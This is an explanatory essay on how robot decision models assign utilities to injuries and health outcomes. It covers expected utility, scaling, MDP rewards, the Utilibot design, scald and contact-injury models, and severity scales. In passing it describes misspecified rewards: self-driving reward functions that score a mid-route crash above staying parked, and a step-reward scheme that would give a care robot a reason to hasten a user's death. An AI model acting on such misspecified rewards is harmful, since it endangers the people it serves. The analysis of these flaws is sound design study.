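# Assigning Numerical Utilities to Injury and Health Outcomes in a Robot's Decision Model

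## How a robot's decision model uses utilities

A robot that works around people has to act without knowing what will happen. A cup it hands over may spill, or someone may cross a floor it has just mopped before the floor dries. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a standard way to program such choices. The designer gives every outcome a number for how good or bad it is, the software estimates how probable each outcome is under each available action, and the robot takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Injuries such as a scald or a broken hip need numbers just as a finished chore does, and those numbers affect how much danger the robot will accept to get the chore done.

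A robot's decision model represents the possible states of the world, the actions the robot can take, and the probabilities and values of the outcomes. The robot uses this model to compute what to do. The value of an outcome is a number called its utility, and designers set utilities so that risky options can be ranked by their probability-weighted average utility. Injuries usually get negative utilities. A loss is the size of a negative utility, so an outcome with a utility of −200 is a loss of 200.

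The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The walker has two acts to choose from, taking it or leaving it. There are two states outside the walker's control, rain and no rain. Act and state together produce an outcome, such as getting wet, or staying dry while lugging an umbrella about. The expected utility of an act A is then

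EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the walker does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In words: multiply each outcome's utility by its probability under the act, add up the products, repeat for every act, and choose the act with the highest total.

### The tea example

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea, and the robot can serve it hot, serve it lukewarm or refuse. Hot tea is worth +1, lukewarm tea is worth +0.6 because it is not as good, and refusing is worth 0. Hot tea scalds the drinker once in 1,000 servings and lukewarm tea once in 100,000. A serving that ends in a scald is worth −200 in total, with no added benefit for the tea.

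| Action (illustrative figures) | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Serve hot tea | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−200) | about 0.799 |
| Serve lukewarm tea | 0.99999 × 0.6 + 0.00001 × (−200) | about 0.598 |
| Refuse | 1 × 0 | 0 |

The robot serves the tea hot. Lukewarm tea is a hundred times safer, but on these figures the extra safety adds only about 0.2 to its utility, while the drop in quality subtracts 0.4. Over 1,000 cups, the robot should be expected to scald someone about once. That scald would not count as a mistake in the model, because the calculation already includes the risk.

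Ranking the outcomes is not enough, because the best choice also depends on how far apart their utilities are. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and walking dry without an umbrella is worth 10, walking dry with one 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so taking it is better. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it is better. Similarly, in the tea case, hot tea ranks first, followed by lukewarm tea, no tea and a scald. A scald loss of 2,000 would keep that ranking but make lukewarm tea the best choice. The designer therefore needs some account of what the differences between utilities measure.

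### What the numbers measure

The classical utilitarians, including Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to measure preference. They work out how much someone values a thing by finding out what gamble that person would swap for it, a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

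The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. A person likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok lies between the other two, we offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds until they are indifferent between the two options. If that happens when the lottery gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

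The tea figures can be read backwards in the same way. Refusing is worth 0, so the loss of 200 amounts to a claim about how risky hot tea could become before it was no better than no tea. Setting (1 − p) × 1 − 200p equal to 0 gives p = 1/201. That is the indifference point, the probability of harm at which the model values acting and not acting equally. A similar sum for the +0.6 shows that a lukewarm cup with no risk at all is worth as much as a hot one that scalds about once in 500 servings. Whoever typed in −200 and +0.6 accepted both of these trades, whether or not they thought about gambles at the time. (Health researchers put questions of this kind to people directly, in a method called the standard gamble.)

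*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goals that belong to the agent itself from goals that belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them. A household robot has no stake in the tea, so it falls under the second case. Its utilities represent the gambles that the designer, or someone the designer consulted, would take on behalf of the person drinking the tea.

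Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved when such numbers exist. Someone's preferences among gambles can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being unable to compare them is ruled out.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
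- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third gamble, at the same probability, into both of two options does not change which is better.

These axioms may be harmless for choices between investments, but they are harder to accept for injuries. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, can be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people balk at this when the outcome is death and the gain is $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, taking a tiny chance of being killed for that sum. Continuity also keeps a designer from treating a scald as infinitely bad. If it were, even the one-in-100,000 risk from lukewarm tea would outweigh every benefit, and the robot would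 never serve anyone.

Independence has the best-known counterexample, from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Replacing a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people now prefer the $2,500 gamble. This switch violates independence, because both options changed in the same way. Similarly, a tea drinker might give up more to remove the last one-in-1,000 chance of a scald than to reduce a larger chance by the same amount, and no single utility for a scald will fit both of her choices. Decision theorists still disagree about whether she is being irrational.

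### Why −1000 means nothing by itself

Even when all four axioms hold, the gambles don't determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale. Amsterdam's 0 and Cardiff's 1 were arbitrary starting values. If they were 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's utility would have to be 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new utility is four times the old one plus one, and every choice stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly use different zeros and units to measure the same temperatures. In general, multiplying all the utilities by any positive number and adding any constant to them doesn't change any decision.

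Multiplying every utility in the tea example by five makes a scald −1000, hot tea +5 and lukewarm tea +3. Adding 200 to the original utilities instead makes a scald 0, refusing 200 and hot tea 201, so none is negative. Neither change affects what the robot does. Its behavior does change if a designer sets a scald at −1000, refusing at 0 and hot tea at +1000. The scald has the same number as in the first rescaling, but it is now only as bad, relative to refusing, as one cup of hot tea is good. This robot would serve tea that scalded almost half of drinkers rather than refuse.

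Rescaling utilities doesn't change the ratios between their differences. In the original example and both rescaled versions, the step from a scald up to refusing is 200 times as large as the step from refusing up to hot tea. In the last version, the two steps are the same size. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), a design for a household robot, assigns death a utility of −1000, and that figure is therefore informative only relative to the other entries on the scale.

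Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction also gives no basis for equating one person's utility of 200 with another's. Two people can accept exactly the same gambles, and so have the same utilities, even if the outcomes range from torment to bliss for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. If the adult who asked for tea benefits and a toddler at the table is scalded, the designer needs an extra assumption to put both outcomes on the same scale.

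### Single steps and whole courses of events

So far the robot has made one choice, but making tea takes a sequence of them: fill the kettle, boil it, pour, carry the cup, and hand it over. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states (the cup is in the gripper, the person is reaching for it), actions (let go, hold on, step back), transition probabilities (the chance of each next state), and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected utility.

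Rewards and utilities are easy to confuse. A reward is the number the robot gets for one step. A utility, in an MDP, belongs to a whole course of events from start to finish. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the relation, when later rewards count in full, as

G(τ) = Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where τ is the course of events, or trajectory, and R is the reward function, the rule that gives a number for moving from state s_t to state s_{t+1} by action a_t. Engineers in different fields have different words for G. In reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy by trial and error, it is the "return"; in control theory it appears with its sign reversed, as a "cost" to keep low.

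The total reward should match the designer's judgment, but rewards that look reasonable individually can add up to a total that nobody wants. Suppose the tea robot gets +1 at the moment of handover and −200 if the drinker is scalded a few seconds later. The total is then −199, but the example requires −200 because the scald should replace the benefit. The designer has to withhold the +1 until the cup is safely empty or make the penalty −201. Such a small discrepancy will seldom matter, but Knox and colleagues found much worse ones in published research on self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both totals, seven gave the crash a higher total, though the penalty for crashing may have looked severe to the people who chose it.

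Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not establish whether it is legitimate to add up rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that their theorem usually concerns single decisions, though it also applies to gambles whose outcomes are whole trajectories. In that case, the theorem gives each trajectory a utility but does not show how to divide that utility among the steps. Bowling and colleagues point out that a step's reward can always be defined as the change in utility it brings, but computing that reward may require a memory of everything that came before.

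Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, identify the extra condition, which they call additivity, that allows utilities to be simply added. It implies, among other things, that when some parts of a trajectory are already fixed, the robot can ignore them and optimize the rest. This may well fail for injuries. A second scald on a hand already burned that morning could be much worse than a first, but a model whose states don't record the first burn will assign a penalty of 200 to each. For preferences that depend on the past, one remedy they suggest is to include more of the past in the state, so that "person with a burned hand" becomes a separate state.

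They also show that rewards can be rescaled in fewer ways than utilities. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which choice is best, but adding a constant to each reward can, because a longer sequence of steps includes the constant more times. For example, adding 0.1 to the reward for each step would make ten unnecessary trips across the kitchen worth as much as a hot cup of tea.

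### What the example takes for granted

The calculation that sent the robot off with a hot cup used assumed figures. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a scald has to come from records of spills or a model of hot liquid on skin, and it means little until someone specifies how bad a burn must be to count as a scald. The 200 stands for a gamble, and people asked to put a figure on a burn may give different answers depending on how the question is worded and whether they have ever had one. The +1 is an arbitrary choice of unit, but setting the ratio of 200 to 1 requires a judgment about how bad a scald is compared with how good it is to get the tea.

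Some readers will find that last phrase absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four major challenges to that theory: incommensurable goods, unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Goods are incommensurable when they have no common scale of value. In the example, 200 pleasant cups of tea exactly make up for one scald. A reader who rejects that might think 200 is too low and about 20,000 would be right. Or they might think no number of cups would be enough, in which case the mistake is adding the two together, and assigning a larger loss to the scald would not fix it.

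## The Utilibot: a household robot scored on vital signs

In the tea example, the loss of 200 was somebody's judgment of how bad a scald is. A designer who distrusts such judgments might try to derive the number from measurements of the human body instead. In 2005 Cloos proposed the Utilibot, a household robot that would choose actions by their expected effect on its user's blood pressure, temperature and other vital signs. He reported no experiment. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a review of 48 designs for ethical machines, describes the Utilibot as a realistic thought experiment and lists no evaluation for it. More than half of the designs in the review had an informal evaluation or none. The Utilibot is still useful to study because Cloos gave actual figures for health and explained how a robot would use them.

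Cloos started from the dangers of the home. Accidents in American homes cause 12 million nonfatal injuries a year, and the most common fatal ones are falls, poisonings, and fires or burns. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had conceded that robots could not obey a rule against harming people, because nobody could build one perceptive enough to apply a concept like "harm". Cloos concluded that designers should make harm measurable, using data such as blood pressure readings, which a robot can receive even if it can't recognize harm.

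The design is utilitarian, meaning that an action is right if it produces at least as much well-being as any alternative. Critics had objected that no machine could work out all the consequences of its possible actions. Cloos replied that utilitarianism sets the standard for a right action but need not be the method for finding one, and he used expected utility as the method.

### From sensors to actions

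The user wears a wireless monitor that sends the robot readings of heart activity (ECG), blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The user also fills in a medical questionnaire, and the robot records a baseline for later comparison. The first version, Utilibot 1.0, looks after one person in a laboratory home full of sensors. Its decision software, the Wellnet, has four modules.

The user network estimates the person's health. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables such as high blood pressure, numbness and stroke, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of conditional probabilities for each effect. Cloos would take the probabilities from medical experts and published statistics, then adjust them to the user. High blood pressure multiplies the risk of a stroke by about four. The network also links each moment to the next, so current readings change the forecast.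 The robot can compute, for example, the probability of a stroke in someone who has had one before, has high blood pressure but not diabetes, feels numb, and shows a suspicious heart trace. People often overlook the small strokes that come before a major one, so a robot that noticed them could save lives.

To illustrate how the signs combine, using invented figures, suppose the user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stroke in any given hour, and the suspicious trace appears in 80% of strokes but also in 1% of hours without one. The trace alone raises the probability of a stroke to only about 0.8%. Suppose also that numbness is 100 times as common during a stroke as otherwise, and that, whether or not the user is having a stroke, the presence of one sign doesn't change the chance of the other. With both signs, the probability rises to about 44%.

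The environment network applies the same method to the house. It holds the probability of a fall given a wet floor, for example, or of poisoning given carbon monoxide. The robot identifies household products with a bar-code or radio-tag reader, looks them up in a database of poisons, and marks them on a map of the home. The map also gives the probability of an injury at each place, such as a fall in a wet kitchen.

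The decision network combines these two with the robot's possible actions and assigns utilities to the outcomes. It draws the actions from stored plans that list each step's requirements and effects. To heat water for tea, for instance, the robot needs water and a hot stove. By itself, the network can compare only single choices.

The last module, the planner, turns the problem into an MDP and solves it by policy iteration. This method starts with some policy, works out the long-run value of every state under it, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. It repeats the last two steps until no switch helps. The designer settles conflicts between speed and safety through the rewards. If the user is having a stroke, reaching the telephone or the user earns a high reward and every other state carries a heavy penalty, so the robot doesn't take a longer route. It then calls the emergency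 services, sends them the readings, and gives the user oxygen and an aspirin.

### Three chores and their dangers

Utilibot 1.0 has three ordinary chores: mopping the floor, making tea and cleaning the kitchen countertop. When the robot mops, the danger is that someone will fall on the wet floor. The robot should learn when people usually walk through the kitchen, check the user's calendar, and mop when nobody is likely to cross the floor before it dries. If it is unsure, it can ask whether the user will need the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

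When the robot makes tea, Cloos's concern was the stove. A burner left on could burn someone or start a fire, and a gas stove could leak, so the robot must check that it has turned the stove off. He did not discuss scalds from the cup. When the robot cleans the countertop, the danger is poisoning, because cleaning spray can land on fruit that someone later eats. The robot therefore receives a negative reward for spraying food, and in training it must learn to link that penalty to the illness that might follow.

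### The scale and the fever

On Cloos's scale, death scores −1000 and optimal vital signs score +1000. If a temperature above 108°F (42.2°C) is fatal, it scores −1000, while a high fever of 104°F (40°C) might score −800. Combinations of readings also get scores, such as the heart trace, raised blood pressure and rapid pulse of a heart attack. A multiattribute utility function combines the scores for separate features, so the designer doesn't have to list every possible combination.

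Cloos claimed that this avoids arbitrariness because the optimal values of vital signs depend on human biology rather than on who designs the robot. Optimal blood pressure, for example, is about 120/80. He was right that the body's limits are facts, though they are less sharp than a single cutoff suggests. Schmidt, Hinzmann and colleagues treated a 73-year-old man whose core temperature had passed 42°C in a sauna, and he recovered after weeks in hospital (*Surviving a classic heat stroke/hyperthermia > 42 °C*, 2024). They call such survivals extremely rare.

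But the facts about the two ends of the scale don't determine the spacing between them. Take 98.6°F as the optimal temperature, a figure Cloos didn't give, and let the score fall in a straight line to −1000 at 108°F. A fever of 104°F then scores about −149. His −800 uses the same fatal limit and a different curve, and no fact about the species picks out one of them. As with the tea, an equivalent gamble shows what −800 means:

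p × (−1000) + (1 − p) × 1000 = −800, so p = 0.9

A 104°F fever is therefore as bad as a 90% chance of death with a 10% chance of perfect health. Suppose the robot could give a drug that kills 85% of the people who take it and restores the rest to perfect health. The drug's expected utility is −700, which is better than the fever's −800. The robot would therefore give the drug, though few people with a fever would agree to take it.

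The figure of −800 looks too low, even if it reflects the danger that a fever signals as well as the fever itself. *Fever and hypothermia represent two populations of sepsis patients* (Thomas-Rüddel, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,542 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 27% of those with a temperature of at least 39.1°C (102.4°F) died within 28 days, a lower share than in any of the cooler groups. If all the survivors had returned to optimal health, a 27% risk of death would be worth +460 on Cloos's scale. They surely didn't, but they would have to average about −726 to bring the figure down to −800. These patients were also already gravely ill, and someone at home with flu and the same temperature is presumably in much less danger.

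Other patients fare worse at a similar temperature. *Fever in the ICU* reports that 70.6% of ventilated COVID-19 patients whose temperature peaked above 104°F died, as did all 14 whose temperature passed 105°F. Under the same generous assumption about survivors, a 70.6% risk of death gives a utility of about −412. The danger depends on the illness, so temperature alone can't determine the utility. The user network could supply a diagnosis, but then the score should be assigned to the person's prospects rather than to a temperature of 104°F.

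Hospitals also score vital signs, but they space the scores differently. The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, runs from 0 to 20, and *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* notes that England's health service now requires an updated version in ambulances and acute hospitals. The scoring table reproduced in *Analysis of the effects of early screening combined with blood lactate* adds 2 points for a temperature of 39.1°C or more. A high fever alone therefore moves a patient a tenth of the way from the best NEWS score to the worst, but nine tenths of the way down Cloos's scale. The comparison is loose, because nurses use NEWS points to decide when to call for help, and the points were never meant as utilities.

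Warning scores use different cutoffs for different patients. Belgian geriatricians used expert consensus and published research to design a version for frail older people. NEWS gives no points for a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) between 111 and 219, while the geriatric score gives none only between 120 and 189, so a reading of 200 adds points only on the geriatric score. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) tested both scores on 511 patients and found that the geriatric score predicted deterioration within 12 hours more accurately. This counts against using one set of values for everyone, although the Utilibot's personal baseline would help. Data on who deteriorates can show where a warning should start, but not how much worse one condition is than another.

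### Scores for a moment and scores for a life

Cloos has a possible defense against the fever calculation, because he distinguishes a state's reward from its long-run utility in a footnote. If −800 is only the reward for one step spent with a fever, it can't be used directly to evaluate a gamble with the rest of someone's life.

Suppose the robot looks ahead ten steps. A fever that lasts one step, followed by nine steps of optimal health, totals −800 + 9000 = 8200. The lethal drug carries an 85% chance of ten steps at −1000 and a 15% chance of ten steps at +1000, for an expected total of −7000, so the robot now correctly leaves the fever untreated.

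The repair works here because the model keeps subtracting 1000 at every step after the user dies. If death instead ends the sequence and counts once, a dying user with two more steps of fever, at −800 each, would total −2600, while dying at once would total −1000, so the robot would have a reason to hasten the death. Cloos specified neither the length of a step nor what the model counts after death, and the repair depends on both. He also introduced −800 as a utility in the decision network. The designer takes utilities from vital signs rather than by adding up rewards, sets rewards separately in the planner, and relies on training to connect the two.

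It is also unclear whether the utilities apply to changes in health or to conditions. Cloos wrote that a positive change in health gets a positive utility and a negative change a negative one, but his scale assigns values to conditions, from −1000 for being dead to +1000 for having optimal vital signs. A patient who improves from −800 to −600 gets +200 if the robot scores the change and −600 if it scores the condition.

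This matters most for injuries that heal. Adding up the changes in score gives the final score minus the starting one. If a scald takes someone from +1000 to +900 and the burn then heals, the changes of −100 and +100 cancel, so the injury doesn't affect the total, whether it hurt for an hour or a month. Scoring the person's condition at each step does count the time spent injured, but then the designer has to deal with the problem about death.

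### What vital signs miss

A scald might not take anyone down to +900. Pain can raise the pulse and blood pressure, but neither is a reliable measure of it. Larsson, Wennberg and Wibring (2025), in *Pain assessment and management of adult patients in the Swedish EMS*, compared vital signs with pain ratings in more than 86,000 ambulance cases. They found no significant link between heart rate and severe pain, and only weak links for breathing rate and blood pressure. Chest and abdominal pain were the most common complaints, so the results may not apply exactly to burns. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* similarly warns that changes in children's vital signs are nonspecific and often fail to reveal pain.

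A person with a badly burned hand could thus score almost the same as before the accident, as could someone whose stroke left an arm paralyzed but whose blood pressure and temperature have returned to normal. The geriatric warning score partly addresses this by counting pain as a separate item. Patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, and staff use an observation scale for people with advanced dementia. Cloos has the Utilibot ask its user about crushing chest pain, but the answer only helps it detect a heart attack, and version 1.0 assigns no utility to the pain itself.

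The scale also has no values for completed chores, such as a mopped floor or a cup of tea. Cloos gave the planner's goal state a fixed positive reward but did not say how large it should be. A robot with no reward for mopping would never mop if it counted only the risk of a fall, and one with too large a reward would mop while people were walking through.

In the invented tea example, the robot's choice depends heavily on the missing number. If a scald barely affects vital signs, a serving that causes one might be worth −10 instead of −200. With hot tea still at +1 and refusing at 0, the indifference point moves from a scald risk of 1 in 201 to 1 in 11. The robot would then serve tea that scalded one drinker in twelve, even though every health score came from a medical instrument.

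Later designers continued to choose such numbers by hand. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a care robot gets +1 for obeying a resident, −0.7 for disobeying, −0.1 for each follow-up, and −1 for physically restraining someone, so ten follow-ups count as much against the robot as one physical restraint.

### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Cloos planned to broaden the measure of well-being in later versions. Utilibot 2.0 would score pleasure and pain, using a questionnaire about how healthy the user feels and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels as it happens. A painful burn would then count even if the user's pulse stayed steady. The robot would also suggest exercise, read aloud and listen to the user's worries. Because its sensors could no longer detect the full state, it would use a partially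 observable MDP, in which the robot assigns a probability to each state it might be in.

Scoring pleasure and pain instead would lose much of the advantage of vital signs. Reports of pain depend on the person and how the question is asked, whereas a thermometer gives about the same reading whoever holds it. The designer would also have to decide where death belongs on the new scale, because a fatal temperature would no longer mark the bottom.

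Utilibot 3.0 would aim at something closer to happiness. Because much of people's happiness depends on others, it would also consider a second person, using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The vital-sign scale gives two people the same end points by stipulating that anyone's death is −1000 and anyone's optimal health is +1000. Happiness scores have no such end points, and a toddler can't fill in a questionnaire to provide one. Adding the two people's scores would also invite an objection that Grau (2010) raises against utilitarian machines in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, that the highest total may require sacrificing one person for another.

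## Predicting an injury and grading its severity

The Utilibot's scale scores a body's condition regardless of its cause. To choose an action, a robot also has to predict injuries, which it can influence only indirectly, through factors such as the water's temperature, the speed of its arm or its grip on a cup. To get from these factors to a prediction such as "a 1 in 1,000 chance of a scald", the robot has to estimate how likely an accident is and how likely that accident is to cause an injury of a given severity.

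P(injury of grade g | action) = P(accident | action) × P(grade g | accident, action)

In the tea example, suppose the robot spills one cup in 250 on the drinker, whatever the temperature (again an invented figure). If a quarter of hot spills burn deeply enough to count as a scald, the chance of a scald per serving is 1 in 1,000. If only one lukewarm spill in 400 causes a scald, the chance is 1 in 100,000. The robot can estimate the chance of a spill from its own record. The chance that a spill causes a scald depends on how human skin responds to heat, which researchers have studied since the 1940s in controlled burn experiments, mostly on pigs.

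### Hot water on skin

Doctors grade burns by depth. A first-degree burn stays in the epidermis, the thin outer layer of skin. A second-degree burn reaches the dermis below it, and a third-degree burn goes through the dermis and needs a skin graft. The depth depends on the temperature and the length of exposure. According to *Avoiding Tap Water Scalds*, a leaflet from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, most adults will get third-degree burns from two seconds in water at 150°F (66°C). Burns also occur after six seconds at 140°F (60°C) or 30 seconds at 130°F (54°C), and five minutes at 120°F (49°C) could cause a third-degree burn.

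Much of the published advice on scalds goes back to experiments that Moritz and Henriques reported in 1947, but later writers disagree about what the experiments showed. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* cites them as showing a third-degree burn after five seconds at 60°C, but only a second-degree burn after nine minutes at 49°C. In *Development of a Consistent and Reproducible Porcine Scald Burn Model*, Andrews, Kempf and colleagues (2016) explain some of the confusion. The 1947 threshold was the destruction of the full thickness of the epidermis, which later writers mistook for a full-thickness (third-degree) burn.

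Andrews and colleagues pumped hot water onto small patches of skin on anesthetized young pigs and took biopsies over the following week. They detected no damage to the dermis by the third day after five seconds at 60°C, but the same exposure at 80°C or 90°C injured the deep dermis. They offer these thresholds only as a guide, because the tests used pigs rather than people and spills vary.

The harsher official figures exaggerate the milder injury, which makes the robot less careful to avoid the worse one, even if a designer chooses them out of caution. If the robot's model predicts a third-degree burn from a few seconds at either 60°C or 85°C, it shows no benefit from letting the tea cool from 85°C to 60°C, so the robot has no reason to wait.

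Tea is usually hotter than tap water. The firefighters' union IAFF gives 160 to 180°F (71 to 82°C) as the usual serving temperature for hot drinks, and warns that spills at that heat can need skin grafts. Log (2017), in *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, simulated such a drink landing on a clothed lap. His program calculates how heat moves from the soaked fabric into the skin, then adds up the damage at the base of the epidermis:

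Ω = ∫ P exp(−ΔE / RT) dt

Here T is the absolute temperature of the skin at that depth, R is the gas constant, and P and ΔE are constants from the 1947 experiments. Log prints ΔE as 6.28 × 10⁸ joules per mole, but it has to be 6.28 × 10⁵ for the formula to predict any burn. The exponential makes the damage rate rise steeply with temperature, so skin at 60°C is damaged about 30 times as fast as at 55°C. The share of cells that survive is e^(−Ω). Log takes Ω = 0.53 as the threshold for a superficial burn and Ω = 1.0 for a shallow second-degree burn.

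| Temperature of the spilled drink | Damage Ω | Cells still undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 0.227 | about 80% |
| 85°C | 0.973 | about 38% |
| 90°C | 4.267 | about 1% |

A difference of ten degrees separates a spill below the threshold for any burn from one that kills nearly every cell at that depth, and the robot can measure temperature with a cheap thermometer. At 85°C, pulling the wet cloth away after 2.5 seconds halves the damage, from about 0.95 to 0.475. From the same baseline, an epidermis 40 micrometers thick instead of 50 raises the damage to 1.209, and one 80 micrometers thick lowers it to 0.542. Children's skin is about 70% as thick as adults'. The robot can't know the skin thickness or reaction time in the next spill, so it has to run the model over a range of plausible skins, clothes and reaction times and count how often each grade of burn results. It uses that count as the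 second factor in the equation above.

Log also calls his spill a minimum case, in which the liquid only just wets the fabric. A whole cup keeps supplying heat, and he cites work in which cup-sized spills at 82°C burned to a depth of 1 millimeter. A robot that used the 80°C row to predict the burn from a dropped mug would badly underestimate its severity.

### Contact with a moving robot

The robot can also hurt someone by hitting them. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set contact limits for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, in a specification called ISO/TS 15066. It added that material to the main industrial standard, ISO 10218-2, in the 2025 edition. The 2016 limits differ by body part. A robot may press on the face with up to 65 newtons and on the chest or the hand with up to 140. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) The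 specification limits pressure separately, because a sharp edge can injure at a force that would be harmless from a padded arm. When the body part is free to recoil, the force limit doubles, except for the head.

A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact:

v_max = F_max / √(μk), with μ = m_H m_R / (m_H + m_R)

F_max is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part, m_H its mass and m_R the effective mass of the moving robot. The specification lists a hand's mass as 0.6 kg and its stiffness as 75 newtons per millimeter. If the robot's moving parts weigh a hypothetical 10 kg, it can reach about 1.4 meters per second before a blow to a free hand exceeds 280 newtons.

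These limits are less informative than the scald model. The pressure values come from tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt, and the specification uses the 75th percentile of their readings, so the limits mark roughly where pain starts. A robot that calculates expected utility can use them to rule out speeds, but it can't use them to work out the chance of a bruise or a broken finger at, say, twice the limit. The volunteers also included no toddlers or frail people. ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots; ISO has a separate standard, ISO 13482, for robots that provide personal care.

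### Why severity grades are not quantities

Once a model predicts injuries, the robot needs a single scale to grade different kinds, such as burns and fractures. Road safety researchers usually use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which doctors and crash researchers devised around 1970. It grades each injury from 1 to 6: minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and maximal (virtually unsurvivable). A person with several injuries gets the grade of the worst one, called the maximum AIS, or MAIS. The scale mostly reflects the threat to life, so a palm-sized scald would usually be grade 1, however much it hurt.

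The grades are in order, but the gaps between them have no fixed size, so grade 4 is worse than grade 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Averaging the grades therefore gives arbitrary results. Suppose one action is certain to cause a grade 3 injury, and another has equal chances of causing grade 1 and grade 4. The second action looks safer because its average is 2.5 against 3. Relabeling grades 1, 3 and 4 as 1, 4 and 20 keeps them in the same order, but the second action then averages 10.5 against 4 and looks much more dangerous.

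Trauma researchers do arithmetic on AIS grades anyway. The Injury Severity Score, which Baker, O'Neill and colleagues introduced in 1974, adds the squares of the worst grade in each of the three most badly injured body regions. They squared the grades because the result tracked the death rate among patients better than the plain grades did. That is a good reason to use squares in a score that predicts deaths, but it doesn't show that a grade 4 injury is four times as bad to live with as a grade 2.

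A risk matrix contains the same mistake in both its severity and its likelihood ratings. A safety engineer rates each hazard from 1 to 5 on both scales, multiplies the two ratings, and deals with the highest products first. In the illustrative table below, each likelihood class is ten times as probable as the one before, which is a common definition, and each severity class is assumed to be ten times as bad.

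| Severity class (loss) | Likelihood class (probability) | Product | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10) | 5 (1 in 10) | 5 | 1 |
| 2 (100) | 4 (1 in 100) | 8 | 1 |
| 3 (1,000) | 3 (1 in 1,000) | 9 | 1 |
| 4 (10,000) | 2 (1 in 10,000) | 8 | 1 |
| 5 (100,000) | 1 (1 in 100,000) | 5 | 1 |

All five hazards have the same expected loss, yet their products range from 5 to 9, and the rare catastrophe's product ties for the lowest. Each class here stands for a power of ten, so the engineer should add the two numbers instead of multiplying them. With other spacings, neither method will work. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher, and that it can do worse than picking at random where severe hazards tend to be rare. Many hazards follow that pattern, including spilled tea, which causes splashes much more often than deep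 burns.

A matrix may still help a committee list and discuss hazards, but a robot that compares thousands of actions by their matrix scores would repeat the error in every comparison.

### A harm value from 0 to 1

Designers of self-driving cars have to produce a number for injury many times a second. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid doing arithmetic on grades by using a probability instead. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car. For each possible collision it first computes the change in speed that road user A would undergo on hitting B:

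Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The change in speed then gives the harm H:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The coefficients come from American crash records, with separate fits for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c_area depends on where the impact lands. H is the probability that the person's worst injury is at least AIS grade 3, which crash researchers write as MAIS3+.

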